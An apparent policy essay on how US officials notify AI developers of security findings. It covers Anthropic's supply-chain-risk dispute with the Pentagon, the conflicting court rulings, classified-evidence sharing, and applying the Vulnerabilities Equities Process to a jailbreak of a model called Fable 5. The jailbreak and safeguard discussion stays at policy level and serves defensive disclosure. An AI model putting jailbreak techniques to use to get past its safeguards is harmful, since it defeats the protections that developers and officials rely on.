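The courts have disagreed about how much notice Anthropic should have received in its dispute with the Pentagon. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formal notice followed on 4 March. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive the written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, after it had sued.

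The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. One law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The agency can delay both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Challenges under this act go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

#### The appeals court's ruling

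The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one, upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which accepted that Claude posed a risk for several reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once.
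- A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this covers only people with hostile intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, recounts that the court's majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive.

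Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had written the act against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection has force, because Anthropic had stated its two limits openly. Officials could now press a developer both to loosen its model's restrictions and to tighten them. In March the Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much, and in June the Commerce Department acted because Fable 5's restrictions had failed.

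The majority found that the Pentagon had given sufficient notice because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to object. Anthropic says the reasons took 15 days to arrive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a 4 June letter in which Anthropic told the court it had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration. The company therefore waited three months for an answer while the exclusion was in force.

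#### The contrary ruling in California

Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on 27 August, in the case about the other law the Pentagon used. She ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it the notice the Constitution requires. The company knew the Pentagon disliked its contract terms but learned the factual basis for the designation only during the lawsuit.

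She saw no emergency that would excuse this. The Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions of Claude, so it could have waited for a reply before acting on its worries about future versions. It had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Replacing a system can take time even when the danger is real, but it is hard to see why the Pentagon could accept six more months of use and not a few days' notice.

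Secrecy does not explain the officials' silence either. Lin noted that the government had filed its entire record publicly, and the Clearinghouse's list of filings in the Washington case, which runs to 26 August, shows none marked as sealed or classified. From the start, officials could apparently have shared their reasons for the decision that both courts were judging.

Notice might not have changed the result. It would have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude remotely, but the D.C. Circuit's majority relied mainly on restrictions that Anthropic does build in.

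#### What happened next

In September the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, and that Lin's ruling therefore didn't help Anthropic there (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal her ruling.

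On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition, in which the company complains that Hegseth declared the matter urgent in one sentence and that the majority treated the missing notice as harmless. The company adds that an American company now gets less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. That comparison is fair if one sets the ruling beside the 2001 case, though the law on terrorist groups has no matching exception for urgent cases. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

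If the September ruling stands, officials who call an AI danger urgent may be able to act first and explain weeks later. If Lin's reasoning prevails, they will have to show why a short delay would have done harm. They could easily do that during an attack on a hospital, but not after a report that a model finds software flaws that are already catalogued.

### Ways to share secret evidence

**Unclassified summaries.** An agency can often remove the source and keep the part that a developer can act on. Suppose it has intercepted a call in which a foreign officer mentions buying a Mythos 5 login from an employee of one of Anthropic's partners. It could tell the company:

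> A foreign military group has probably obtained a Mythos 5 login from one of your partners since 9 June. We have low confidence in this because we have only one source. Please check partner logins, and speak to us before you close any.

This summary doesn't mention the call, the officer or the employee. In US criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence. Officials could similarly ask whether the developer can check the claim and fix the problem substantially as well with a summary as with the original information. A summary that mentions only "a national security threat" fails that test because it doesn't tell the developer what to check or fix.

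Some developers employ people who are cleared to read classified material. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Unless the Pentagon had since withdrawn that clearance, officials could probably have briefed someone at the company in June. A cleared employee can confirm that the government has real evidence, but usually can't repeat the details to the engineers who would fix the flaw. Officials therefore also need to give the company an unclassified instruction.

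Clearances don't have to take 18 months. In 2013 the FBI gave dozens of bank executives one-day clearances so it could brief them on attacks against their websites. The same method would suit a developer that has never worked with intelligence agencies.

Officials, the developer and whoever reported the flaw can try to replicate it together by running the same prompts. They should agree beforehand on the model version, the number of attempts and what result would count as serious, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the answers. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and evidence with the government and Amazon only in the two weeks after the order, when users had already lost access.

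When the two sides still disagree, an independent technical expert with a security clearance could act as referee, examining the secret evidence and the model and then reporting a conclusion to both. Britain does something similar in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and argues on behalf of a person who can't see it. The special advocate normally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, so they may miss an explanation that only the person could give. A technical referee would have less trouble with this, because they could test many claims directly on the model. The hard part is that the two sides would need to find referees they both trust before an emergency, when neither knows what the dispute will be about.

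### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies already have a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw in its product. If the NSA finds an unknown vulnerability in a phone's operating system, for example, it may want to use the flaw for spying, but foreign spies may find it too. Agencies with an interest in the matter (an "equity") jointly weigh the flaw's usefulness for spying against that risk.

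The White House published the charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known, and the NSA, which acts as secretariat, circulates it to other agencies. They normally have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they have seven more to reach a consensus before an interagency board decides whether to disclose the flaw. Each year, agencies reconsider the flaws they have withheld. The charter treats disclosure as the right choice in the vast majority of cases.

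The following table applies the process's criteria to Amazon's jailbreak only as an illustration. The process covers flaws in products and systems, and nobody has reported using it for a jailbreak.

| Criterion | Typical question about software | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product, and will attackers find the flaw? | Fable 5 was on general sale, and Amazon found the technique within two days |
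| Repair | Will the vendor fix the flaw, and will users install the patch? | Anthropic could protect every user at once with a new classifier |
| Intelligence and law enforcement | Is the flaw useful for operations, and would disclosure reveal a source? | The government can ask for a version with fewer safeguards, and Amazon had already told Anthropic |
| Commerce | Would silence damage relations with industry if it became known? | Yes, because officials depend on developers for information |
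| Foreign relations | Would disclosure or silence harm relations with other countries? | Allied hospitals and companies were using the model |

Every criterion favours telling Anthropic. The case for repair is even stronger than for most software, because a company that runs its own model doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in British hospitals and elsewhere.

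The answer could differ if an agency were watching a foreign group use a jailbreak, because fixing the jailbreak would end that surveillance. The charter gives officials options between full disclosure and silence. They can distribute protective advice without describing the flaw, or inform the vendor indirectly.

The process has weaknesses that a version for AI models should avoid. It excludes some flaws that agencies obtain under confidentiality agreements, so a supplier's contract can prevent a vendor from learning about them. The NSA runs the secretariat, even though it is one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy. Twelve business days is far too long when officials are considering shutting a model down the next day. A better rule for jailbreaks would be to send the developer the technique on the day officials receive it, unless a named official records a reason for withholding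 it and a date to reconsider.

### What the government has promised developers

The government has promised developers very little. The June executive order offers them benchmark results only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for a response and that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation.

Officials could tell the developer more without publishing the test. They might say that its model crossed the threshold for intruding into networks, and on how many attempts, but did not cross the one for writing exploits. The developer would then know which safeguards to strengthen. If it thought the result was wrong, it could ask a second security-cleared team to repeat the test.

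The end of the June dispute gave Anthropic little added protection. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter doesn't define either condition or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

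Anthropic's own promises are more specific. It will give the government early access, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and share each new safeguard it builds in response so that officials can test it. It will also send officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Officials should therefore learn about the next serious jailbreak sooner. But Anthropic has set no deadline and hasn't defined "significant", so it still decides what to report and when.

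Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Spencer Fane's account of the letter mentions a matching promise from the government. Officials have made no public commitment to show Anthropic any new tip about Fable before they act on it.

### What developers owe officials

Officials need this information as much as developers do, because nobody else may know about a dangerous finding. The state laws on incident reports require only a short description, often after harm has occurred. In an emergency, officials would need to know:

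- which version of the model is involved, and whether its safeguards were on
- who has the technique, and whether anyone has used it against a real target
- who has reproduced the result, and in how many attempts
- what weaker models can do with the same prompts
- what the developer has already done, and what it doesn't yet know

A developer shouldn't wait until it can answer all of these questions. It can report a suspected problem within hours, mark what is uncertain and send corrections later. OpenAI's corrections after the Hugging Face attack showed that officials must treat the first report as provisional.

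Customers' privacy limits what a developer can hand over. Jailbreak prompts may contain a client's confidential code, and a hospital's conversations may contain patient records. Federal law lets communications providers give the government the contents of messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but how that law applies to AI companies is less clear. In most cases the developer can remove the customer's details and send only the technique.

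Companies also worry about what will happen to the information they share. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a litigant might subpoena vulnerability data shared through the clearinghouse. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some participants from liability, but companies have to check that what they share qualifies.

Developers' fear that an honest report will lead to a shutdown may be a bigger obstacle. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by usually waiving the penalty for American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days. Officials could promise not to restrict a model solely because its developer reported a flaw, unless the danger is immediate or the developer refuses to fix the flaw. They would still have to act on a report of an attack in progress, but developers would have less to lose by reporting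 everything else.

### Smaller developers and customers

Large companies have most of the existing channels to officials. Anthropic has staff with security clearances, lawyers in Washington and co-founders who can meet a cabinet secretary. A company with 30 employees may have none of these, but its model could contain a dangerous flaw too. Officials left many smaller firms out of the August briefings on the framework. Spencer Fane points out that Anthropic's commitments are an arrangement between one company and the government, which leaves other developers unsure what Commerce expects of them.

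Ropes & Gray warns that choosing "trusted partners" for early access may create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors. Foreign developers would have to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, and their own governments may object.

A smaller developer needs an official contact who answers at night, a secure way to receive prompts, and somebody who can arrange a one-day clearance. It doesn't need Anthropic's relationship with the White House. CAISI could provide the technical contact, since it is already the industry's main contact for testing. Officials could also publish a standard form for warnings, so that small companies receive the same basic facts as large ones.

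Customers learn even less than small developers. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had no warning of the June order and no say in how it ended. Officials can't consult thousands of customers before an urgent restriction, and trying to would alert attackers. But they could let the developer announce a short transition when the danger allows it. Spencer Fane also advises customers to write notice requirements into their contracts. With notice, a hospital that uses a model to check its software for flaws could switch to another before losing access.
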